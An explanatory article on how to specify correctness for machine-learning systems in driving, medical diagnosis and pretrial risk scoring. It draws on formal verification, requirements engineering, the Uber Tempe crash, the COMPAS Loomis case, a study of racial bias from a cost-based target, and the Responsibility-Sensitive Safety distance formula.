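# Correctness properties for machine learning in driving, medicine and the courts

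## What it means for a learned model to be correct

In computing, a program is correct when it does what its specification requires. A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that a test could expose a violation. A sorting program is easy to specify. Given any list of numbers, it must return the same numbers in ascending order. Someone can write this specification before any code exists, and a tester can later check the code against it.

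Machine learning developers start with examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match most of the labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and probably nobody could. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Developers therefore usually check the model against more examples. They keep part of the data out of training, run the finished model on it, and report how often the output matches the label.

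Learned models now help to drive cars, diagnose disease and inform judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. For these uses, knowing how often a model's outputs match the labels is of little help. People in and around a self-driving car need to know what it will do, in which conditions, and how certain that is. Computer scientists and requirements engineers have worked out a fair amount about what a usable statement of correct behaviour must contain.

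### The trouble with held-out accuracy

A held-out score measures a model's performance on cases from the same collection as its training data. Models used in driving, medicine and the courts also have to handle cases from outside that collection. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives two examples of classifiers failing on such cases. Graffiti on a stop sign made one classifier miss the sign, and noise added to an image of a benign skin lesion made another classify the lesion as malignant.

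Even without tampering, training data usually leave room for many different models that score equally well on held-out cases but behave differently in deployment. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to reveal it by deliberately training several models that perform alike on familiar data and differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models one can train, the less the data determine a single answer. All but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. Testing on unfamiliar data is of limited help, because a model can do well there by accident too.

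To narrow the gap, someone has to know something about the task that the examples don't contain and build it into the model. For example, adding rotated copies of the training images may help a model identify flowers, but it is a poor idea for traffic signs, because an arrow that points left means something different from one that points right.

Plain accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, so overlooking a child lowers a detector's score by the same amount as overlooking a mailbox.

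### Wing's three formulas

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, comes to the problem from formal verification, the branch of computing that proves properties of programs mathematically. Its basic claim has the form

M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M is the thing under examination, either a program or an abstract model of a larger system, and P is the property it should have. In Wing's example M is a program whose parts use locks to share resources, and P is freedom from deadlock, the state in which every part waits for another and nothing moves. A proof covers all possible runs at once, which testing can't do when there are too many runs to try. An attempt at proof can also turn up a counterexample, a particular input or run that breaks P, and engineers can use it to repair the program.

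Few systems behave well in every conceivable setting, so verifiers often add a description of the surroundings:

E, M ⊨ P

A system M is correct with respect to a property P if it satisfies P given its environment E. If M is the code that runs a printer, E might be the operating system. For a self-driving car, Wing takes M to be the whole car, E to be the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings around it, and P to be a property such as safety.

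Her own proposal, for learned models, is

D, M ⊨ P

where M is now the model itself, for instance the vision component inside the car, and D is the data. D covers the available data, which developers use for training and testing, and the unseen data, which the model will meet in use. Developers can inspect the available data. About the unseen data they can only make assumptions, and the formula gives those assumptions a place where others can read and dispute them.

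Wing mentions driving, diagnosis and court decisions but works out what the symbols stand for only for the car. The diagnosis and court columns below extend her scheme.

| Symbol | Driving | Diagnosis | Pretrial release |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | The pedestrian detector; with E, the whole car | A classifier for eye scans; with E, the classifier plus camera and referral software | A risk score; with E, the score plus the rule that turns it into a recommendation |
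| E | Traffic, roads, pedestrians, buildings | The clinic, its patients, the specialists who receive referrals | The court, the police, the support that released defendants get |
| D | Labelled road images, and the images the car will meet | Past scans with confirmed diagnoses, and future patients' scans | Past defendants' records and outcomes, and those of future defendants |
| P | Detects at least a stated share of pedestrians within braking distance | Flags at least a stated share of patients who have the disease | Of defendants scored at 20%, about 20% miss court |

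Every entry in the bottom row is about frequencies. In traditional verification, P usually begins with "for all", as in "for all integers x, the program returns a positive number". Hardly any useful learned model has a property like that. No detector finds every pedestrian, and a predicted 20% risk that a defendant will miss court isn't refuted when the defendant turns up. The inputs come from a world that mathematicians can at best describe as a random process, and the outputs come with probabilities, so P has to state how often something holds.

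*Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) shows how to write such claims in formal logic. In its notation, ℙ₍₀.₉₅,₁₎ψ means that the statement ψ holds with a probability greater than 0.95, up to and including 1. Another operator expresses conditional probability, as in "given that a patient has the disease, the model flags the patient with a probability above 0.9". The notation doesn't provide a way to check whether such a sentence is true, which Kawamoto leaves to later work.

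A probability must also be defined over a population of cases. Wing proposes that P should hold over data distributions, meaning descriptions of which cases occur and how often, but only those that real circumstances produce, since no model works for arbitrary data. She concedes that describing unseen data requires assumptions, which may be the same ones used to build the model. She suggests checking the description of D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it as failures appear. With either approach, a proof that D, M ⊨ P is only as good as the description of D, which may not cover a hospital with different cameras or a county with different policing.

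### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Requirements engineers, whose job is to establish what a system must achieve before anyone builds it, arrived at a similar formula in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes it as

E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to hold in the world. E is a set of assumptions about the world that are supposed to be true whatever the machine does. S is the specification, in the narrow sense of one that may refer only to events at the boundary between the machine and the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S without further facts.

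Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers want it to come to their floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read some sensors. A list of facts about lifts connects the two, for instance that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor is running upward. Jackson and Pamela Zave set out the full scheme in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", also from 1997. Zave later said the paper shows that the environment "is the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

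Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. The requirement R is that the car hits nobody who is crossing. The specification S requires the braking controller to brake whenever the detector reports, with enough confidence, a pedestrian within the safety distance. Meeting S ensures R only under the assumptions E that people on the crossing are visible to the camera and that the detector gives a confident output whenever a visible person is there. For someone building only the controller, the detector is part of the environment, since, as Jackson points out, the boundary depends on what one is building. If a small child steps out in fog and the detector's confidence stays under the threshold, the car drives on and hits the child. R has then failed even though the controller met S, because S did not require it to brake below the threshold.

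In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) built a version of this case in a driving simulator, using a standard detector trained on a general collection of photographs. With weather and clothing contrast held fixed, the detector found adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. Children on a crossing are well within the conditions such a car should handle, so the fault lay in an assumption about which pedestrians the detector could detect.

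The researchers then tried several repairs. Retraining the detector on 1,000 labelled images of children cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather. Changing the controller instead, so that it braked gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85%, reduced child collisions to 8%, or 2 runs in 25. They also rewrote the requirement and its assumptions to include explicit limits on visibility and graded guarantees about braking. A failure of this sort can therefore be addressed by changing S, E or R, and narrowing the guarantee takes the least effort. The numbers are weak evidence because they come from one simulator and one learned component, with as few as five runs per pedestrian type in the fog tests. They illustrate the method better than they estimate any collision rate.

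### The model, the system and the people using it

One attempted repair used a larger detector, which raised the score on a standard accuracy measure from 0.47 to 0.55 but increased processing time per image from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. The car still braked too late in short-distance scenarios, so the model's improved accuracy had not fixed the behaviour that mattered. Bennaceur and colleagues attributed the late braking to the slower processing, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, since a car travels only about two centimetres in 1.6 milliseconds at 50 km/h.

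A model can also make errors that don't endanger the system it is part of. Seshia shows two kinds of misclassification by the neural network in a simulated emergency braking system, one harmless and the other hazardous. He advises engineers to start from a property of the whole system that doesn't mention the network's inputs or outputs, such as "the distance between this car and any object always exceeds Δ", and then work back to the model errors that would violate that property.

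An account of what makes a model correct should also include people. In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to establish that the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its label switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

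That was a failure of the model, and the surrounding system made it worse. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so it could not determine that the pedestrian was moving into the car's path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to step in during emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. She was likely distracted by streaming video, according to *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* in IEEE Spectrum. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision.

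The car reported no sensor or system fault on that trip. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Uber's staff already knew that people might cross midblock. By then the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing this way, and their training covered the possibility.

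Medicine and the courts have the same three levels. An eye-scan classifier may be accurate while the clinic's software sends its referrals to an inbox that nobody reads. A risk score may be sound, but the rule that converts it into "release" or "detain" may be too harsh, or judges may follow it only in some cases. A specification for the model alone doesn't cover these failures.

### Behaviour and outcomes

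A behaviour requirement specifies what the system should do in a given situation. For example, a car should give way to a pedestrian, a classifier should not grade a blurred scan, and a risk score should stay the same when only the defendant's name changes. An outcome requirement specifies results over many cases, such as fewer serious injuries per million miles, fewer patients losing their sight, or fewer missed court dates with no increase in detention.

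Conduct requirements and outcome requirements call for different evidence. A single recording can show that a car failed to give way, but showing that a fleet injures too many people takes data from a great many miles and something to compare them with. A system can also meet one kind of requirement and fail the other. A fleet might injure fewer people than human drivers do and still mishandle one kind of crossing every time, and its good average would not help the people who use that crossing. A car could also obey every written rule of conduct and have a poor injury record because the rules left something out, as Uber's design did. Outcome requirements can catch such omissions, but only after the harm has occurred. Most serious specifications will need both kinds of requirement.

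### Counting errors

Many requirements on a model are based on counts of right and wrong outputs. In an invented example, a classifier screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. It gives each patient a score, and the clinic flags everyone who scores above a chosen threshold.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
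| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- The base rate, or how common the disease is in this population, is 100/1,000 = 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, 80/100 = 80%. The false negative rate is the remainder, the 20% it misses.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 810/900 = 90%. The false positive rate is the remainder, 10%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease, 80/170, or about 47%.

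Accuracy here is 890/1,000, or 89%. A "classifier" that flags nobody would score 90% and find no disease at all.

The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. In a population of 1,000 people where 2% have the disease, the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 16 of the 20 true cases along with 98 healthy people, so the positive predictive value drops to 14%. This is one reason any claim about performance has to include D, the description of the data.

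Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. The clinic might catch 95 of the 100 cases but raise 270 false alarms. Bennaceur and colleagues found the same tradeoff when a changed model and threshold missed fewer children but braked more often for no reason. Uber's one-second delay was a way to reduce false alarms, but it meant later braking in real emergencies.

Calibration is a property of a model's scores before anyone applies a threshold. A model is calibrated if about 20% of the patients it scores at 20% have the disease, and likewise at other scores. This is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it without distinguishing between patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a model that gives all of them a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated.

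The same table applies in court, with "misses court" in place of "has the disease". A false positive is a defendant marked as high risk who would have appeared. The counts are harder to obtain because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared. They also depend on which recorded event the developers chose as the target variable.

### Properties that resist formal statement

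Wing allows that some of what people want from these systems, such as transparency and ethics, has yet to be formalised and perhaps can't be. Verification, she writes, "will be limited to what can be formalized." The published version of *Trustworthy AI* adds that legal, policy and social norms could offer a partial solution by providing a context in which a narrower, formal question has an answer.

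Jackson's account of the environment suggests why it is so hard to define correctness for a learned model. Engineers design a keyboard so that there is never any doubt whether someone hit a key, but nobody designed streets that way, and people can disagree about whether one car hit another. The same problem arises in Kawamoto's logic, where formulas can refer to the correct label of an image but a person has to determine whether the image shows a panda.

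Seshia's advice helps a great deal with braking, because engineers can measure distance even if they can't define a pedestrian. It is much less clear what a court could measure instead. A defendant may want a reason that she can understand and contest. A specification can require every score to come with a list of the factors behind it, and a test can confirm that the list is there, but a judge has to decide whether the list is a good reason to keep her in jail.

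## Fixing the use, the target and the standard of comparison

In Wing's formula D, M ⊨ P, D is the data and P is the property, and people start choosing both long before anyone writes a specification. A hospital buys a risk score for one purpose and then finds another use for it. A developer picks the database column a model will learn to predict. These choices determine what will count as correct in a later test, even though they look like purchasing or engineering decisions.

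### Intended use

An intended use states what task a system is for, who will act on its output, and in which population and setting. Makers of self-driving cars have the most developed way of writing this down. They specify a car's operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only on access-controlled freeways with good lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

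A narrow domain makes a specification easier to meet because the properties only have to hold inside it, but the developer must also plan for the car leaving it. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer should provide evidence that the car drives safely within its domain, detects when it has left, and then hands over to a human driver or reaches a state of minimum risk. If the evidence is too weak, the developer may have to restrict the domain further. For example, a car that drives badly in rain can still be correct if its domain excludes rain, provided it can detect rain.

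The domain of a working service keeps changing. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its driverless taxis already handle, and describes snowier weather as work in progress. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026 but had not yet begun fully driverless testing on the city's freeways. These are the company's own statements, but they show that a claim about the safety of "the Waymo car" must specify a city, a road type and a season before anyone can test it.

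Developers can't foresee everything a car will meet. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers should document their assumptions about the car's surroundings and keep checking them after launch. If a problem is severe, they should take the fleet off the road until they have fixed it.

Medical devices in the United States come with indications for use, which state the condition a device addresses and the patients it is for. An eye-scan classifier might be indicated for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye disease. A car can check its surroundings for rain, but the classifier cannot detect that a patient is twelve, or already under treatment, unless someone builds in a check. Keeping its use within the stated limits therefore depends mostly on the clinic reading and following the label.

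The limits have been looser still in criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate their risk of reoffending from one to ten. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Probation and parole departments used such tools first, and sentencing judges adopted them later.

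Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing gave him high scores on all three COMPAS scales. It also included a warning not to use the scores to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge named them among the reasons for ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision. The judge later said the sentences would have been the same without the scores.

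The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. They may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the terms of supervision, and to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, though it may not be the deciding factor in that assessment. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court reasoned that sentencing also serves purposes such as deterrence and retribution, which COMPAS does not address. But when the options are probation and prison, finding that a man can't be supervised safely in the community largely decides that he will be imprisoned, so it is hard to see how a judge could separate the permitted use from the forbidden one.

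The court also required sentencing reports to carry written cautions, including one that nobody had yet completed a validation of COMPAS for Wisconsin's population. Freeman, in a law-review comment, objects that the court offered only warning labels against relying too heavily on the score. Loomis's own report had carried a warning, which is some evidence for her view. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, the tool's developer, presented the ruling as permission to keep using COMPAS to aid sentencing, but also quoted the court's condition that judges observe its limits.

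### The target variable

A model learns to predict a recorded quantity, its target variable. People often care about something that nobody recorded, such as illness or crime, so the developer picks a substitute. Outsiders can rarely see how much that choice matters, because companies keep their models private. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues were able to examine a commercial model's inputs, outputs and target together in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

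The model helped select patients for care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems apply tools like it to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year's insurance claims, excluding race.

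At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at a given score.

The model was built to predict costs, and it did so well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. To explain the difference in costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, jobs and child care, and to distrust and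 discrimination within medicine.

The study's best-known result, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No retrained model produced this rise. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

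| Target | Share of all costs among those selected | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at predicting what it was trained to predict. A developer who compared only their predictive performance could have defended any of them, even though the choice of model can nearly double the share of Black patients.

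The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. An experimental target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, and required no new statistical technique.

A count of chronic conditions is still a substitute for how sick a patient is, because patients who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The hospital also wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. It assumed that these were the sickest, and using either target leaves that assumption untested.

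The problem is harder in criminal courts. Records show arrests, charges and convictions, so developers use rearrest or a similar measure as a proxy for reoffending. But the police never discover some crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) notes that even the number of someone's previous offences can reflect a history of racial bias in policing.

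Suppose 1,000 people leave custody in each of two districts, and 300 in each reoffend. The police catch 60% of the reoffenders in the first district and 30% in the second, so they rearrest 180 people in the first and 90 in the second. A model that gives everyone in the first district a risk of 18% and everyone in the second a risk of 9% is perfectly calibrated for rearrest. But both figures are too low as estimates of reoffending, and they make the first district look twice as dangerous as the second when the true rate is 30% in both. Collecting more arrest records from the same police forces would not correct these errors.

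The size of this distortion is difficult to estimate for real scores. The hospital researchers could check the model against blood tests, but courts have no comparable measure of undetected crime. Courts also observe rearrest only among the people they release. One partial remedy is to predict only violent offences, where the police arguably have less discretion about whom to arrest, but these may be harder to predict. In a Californian validation cited by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, COMPAS's general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but its violence scale did not.

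In medicine, models often learn to predict a doctor's opinion as a substitute for the disease itself. For example, a dermatologist labels photographs of skin lesions, and a model learns to reproduce the labels. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 article for clinicians, the dermatologists who label training images are less accurate on darker skin. Suppose they miss 10% of cancers on light skin and 30% on dark skin (these numbers are invented). A model that reproduces every label will also miss 30% of the cancers on dark skin, but it will get a perfect score on held-out images because the same dermatologists labeled them.

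When specialists disagree about an image, developers often use the majority vote as its label. The score on held-out images then measures agreement with that particular panel. Biopsy results would be a more reliable target, but doctors mostly biopsy lesions that already look suspicious, so biopsied cases are an unrepresentative sample.

### The standard of comparison

Someone has to decide how well a system must perform, usually by comparison with something else. One possible standard is the average human, whose performance is fairly easy to measure because ordinary statistics already describe it. For driving, though, that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Regulators have tended to ask for more. A draft UN regulation from January 2026 requires automated cars to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated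 Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That standard is harder to measure because nobody keeps separate crash figures for careful drivers.

Other comparisons leave the individual human out. A hospital can ask whether a model improves on its current process, or whether it is the best option it could have. The care-management study allows a direct test of both. About 1.3% of the patient records belonged to people enrolled in the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways of filling the same number of places:

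| How the places are filled | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of all costs | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 3.3% | 2.9% | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 10.0% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 7.6% | 6.7% | 29.2% |

One possible property is that the selected patients should account for at least as much chronic illness as those the comparator would select. The cost model's patients account for 4.7%, so it passes against the current process (3.3%) but fails against the health model (7.6%). A vendor could truthfully advertise that the cost model finds 40% more illness than current practice, even though it finds over a third less than the health model, which has a different target.

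Whether the model passes also depends on the measure. If the property concerned the share of Black patients, the cost model would fail even against current practice, because actual enrolment included slightly more Black patients.

The comparison with actual enrolment also makes the simulated rules look better than they are. Actual enrolment depended on administrative conditions, such as which practice a patient attended, and on things doctors knew that were not in the data. The algorithm had also influenced actual enrolment, because its scores had prompted the doctors. Once an institution has used a model for some years, its current practice is partly a result of the model.

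Comparing a system with current practice lets people benefit from an improvement without waiting for something better. But when current practice is bad, a poor system can still pass. The best available alternative is a stricter standard, but someone must first build it, and the standard changes whenever someone builds a better one. In the care-management case, the alternative needed only data that the hospital already held, so the weaker standard is hard to defend.

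### Listing the harms

Before setting any limit on errors, a developer can list who suffers from each kind, how badly, and whether anyone can put it right. For the three running cases a first list might look like this:

| Error | Who is hurt | How badly | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car misses a pedestrian | The pedestrian | Injury or death | Often not |
| Car brakes for nothing | Passengers, drivers behind | Usually a jolt, sometimes a collision | Usually |
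| Model misses a disease | The patient | Late treatment, sometimes death | Depends on the disease and the delay |
| Model raises a false alarm | The patient, and others whose alarms staff then ignore | Needless tests or treatment | Mostly |
| Score is too high for a defendant | The defendant and family | Jail, a lost job or home | Release is possible, but the time is gone |
| Score is too low for a defendant | A possible victim, the court | Anything from a missed hearing to a violent crime | Depends on the offence |

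Real error counts can make such a list more specific. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that a later evaluation of 38,455 hospitalisations found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and that the model would have flagged 22 of them, missed 44 and raised about 159 false alarms.

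Each false alarm does little harm, but together they can lead staff to ignore all alerts, including the 22 correct ones. To prevent this alarm fatigue, *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) treats a limit on false positives as a requirement in its own right.

In the courts, acting on a wrong risk score can hide the error. The American Bar Association, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court cites on this point, has cautioned that placing low-risk offenders among medium- and high-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend. If a score wrongly rates a man as high-risk and a judge imprisons him because of it, prison may lead him to reoffend, and a later audit would then count the prediction as correct.

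Some victims never appear in a system's own data. Nolte and colleagues note that many technical standards cover only physical harm, while broader definitions also include problems such as a car's flawed interactions with emergency responders. If a driverless taxi delays a fire engine, the person who suffers may be several streets away, and the taxi's crash record won't show the harm. Similarly, a sick patient whom the care-management model passed over would have had no reason to suspect it.

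### Signs of a bad choice

Developers can detect some badly chosen targets with data they already have. The hospital study detected one by finding that patients with equal scores differed on a second measure of health. Anyone with a second measure can make the same check, and can retrain the model on it to see whether different people qualify. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study, describes a method that needs fewer cases. It reports that the method could pick out the less biased target in the same choice between costs and chronic conditions, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available.

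Labels that contradict common knowledge are another warning. Giunchiglia and colleagues discuss a collection of driving videos with 243 logical rules for its labels, for instance that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Some of the training labels broke these rules by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing. At least 89% of the predictions from models trained on the videos broke one or more rules.

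A model may also predict its target from an easier cue than the one its developers intended. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers used children's chest scans as the comparison group for scans showing Covid, and their models learned to tell adults from children. The developers would have caught this before training if they had asked what else differed between the two groups of scans.

Documents tend to show when a use is badly chosen. With COMPAS, the sentencing report ruled out using the score for the decision the prosecutor wanted it for. An expert for Loomis testified that a judge could not tell whether the tool was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. A hospital buying a diagnostic model can look for the same gaps by comparing the model's indications for use with its own patients.

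Sometimes no better target exists. Kusner and Loftus see a warning sign when demographic facts such as ethnic origin influence nearly every piece of information a model could use, or when earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. They argue that an algorithm would then only hide the faults of a system that needs more basic reform.

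## Specifying safe driving

A car's operational design domain sets out where and when it may drive itself, but not how it should drive there. No car can meet a requirement that it never be in a collision, because a car with traffic on every side can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car can avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot.

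A specification of safe driving therefore has to be weaker. People have tried writing it as a formula, a translation of traffic law into logic, a ranked list of rules, and a comparison with a good human driver.

### A formula for the gap between cars

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. A car that follows it should never cause a collision, and should leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes. The model is based on an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It expresses five common-sense rules in mathematics. Drivers should not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that nobody has given them. They should be careful where they can't see well, and they should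 avoid any accident they can without causing another.

The rule about the car ahead shows the method. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and neither ever reverses. In the worst case, the lead car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, may speed up during that time, and then brakes until it stops. Let v be the rear car's speed and u the lead car's, both in metres per second, and let ρ be the response time in seconds. Let a be the rear car's maximum acceleration while responding, b its minimum braking afterwards, and B the lead car's maximum braking, all in metres per second squared.

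1. While responding, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. While braking to a stop, it covers a further (v + aρ)²/2b.
3. The lead car covers u²/2B before it stops.

The rear car needs a gap at least as long as the difference between its own stopping distance and the lead car's:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the lead car. Once both are moving at the same speed, the gap can only shrink, so it is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

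The table shows the gap between two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) for two values of the rear car's braking. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

| | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance while responding | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Distance while braking | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
| Lead car's stopping distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
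| Minimum gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

Changing one assumed value nearly halves the required gap, and the formula doesn't determine which value is right. Suppose a developer assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it manages only 4 m/s². In the worst case, the car will keep the required 22 metres and still hit the stationary lead car at about 44 km/h. Most of the judgement about what is safe is therefore made in choosing the parameters.

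Being cautious about every parameter doesn't work either. If the model assumed the lead car could stop dead, the last term would vanish and the gap would grow to 65.4 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for robots and people and for dry, wet and icy roads. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption a model like this should make about other road users but doesn't specify the values.

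A minimum gap doesn't prevent a collision by itself, because the gap can shrink when the lead car slows down, so RSS also prescribes a response. Once the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof divides the drive into episodes. Each episode begins with a safe gap, the response prevents a collision, and the episode ends with a safe gap or a stationary car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove the absence of collisions along the direction of travel. In heavy traffic, a car can calculate its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit.

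### Wrong measurements and the question of blame

The proof takes the gap and the speeds as given. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors state that they are defining "nominal" safety, meaning whether a car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. In Jackson's scheme, correct perception would belong to the assumptions E, and it is a large assumption. The Uber car in Tempe never recognized that Elaine Herzberg was moving into its path, so a rule about safe distances would have had little of the information it needed.

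*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the person at the wheel looks elsewhere. An example requirement is to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. Werling and colleagues write that no current perception system can meet this requirement with "probability 1".

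Mobileye's researchers reply that a car should have at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. Werling and colleagues use made-up numbers to show how much redundancy can help. Their car has three pedestrian sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000.

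That estimate depends on the sensors failing for unrelated reasons. If two of them both miss a small child in fog, and such a child appears once in every 1,000 encounters, the car will fail about 90 times as often as estimated. Redundancy protects well against random misses but much less well against missing pedestrians who are hard for every sensor to detect. Some later researchers have instead tried to build uncertain perception into the model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the field, cites one such attempt, along with work that calibrates the parameters on recordings of human driving.

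RSS also assigns blame for a collision to the car that failed to respond properly when the two cars got too close. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a society accepts. A proof can't settle what counts as a reckless cut-in, and drivers in Boston and Singapore may well disagree about it.

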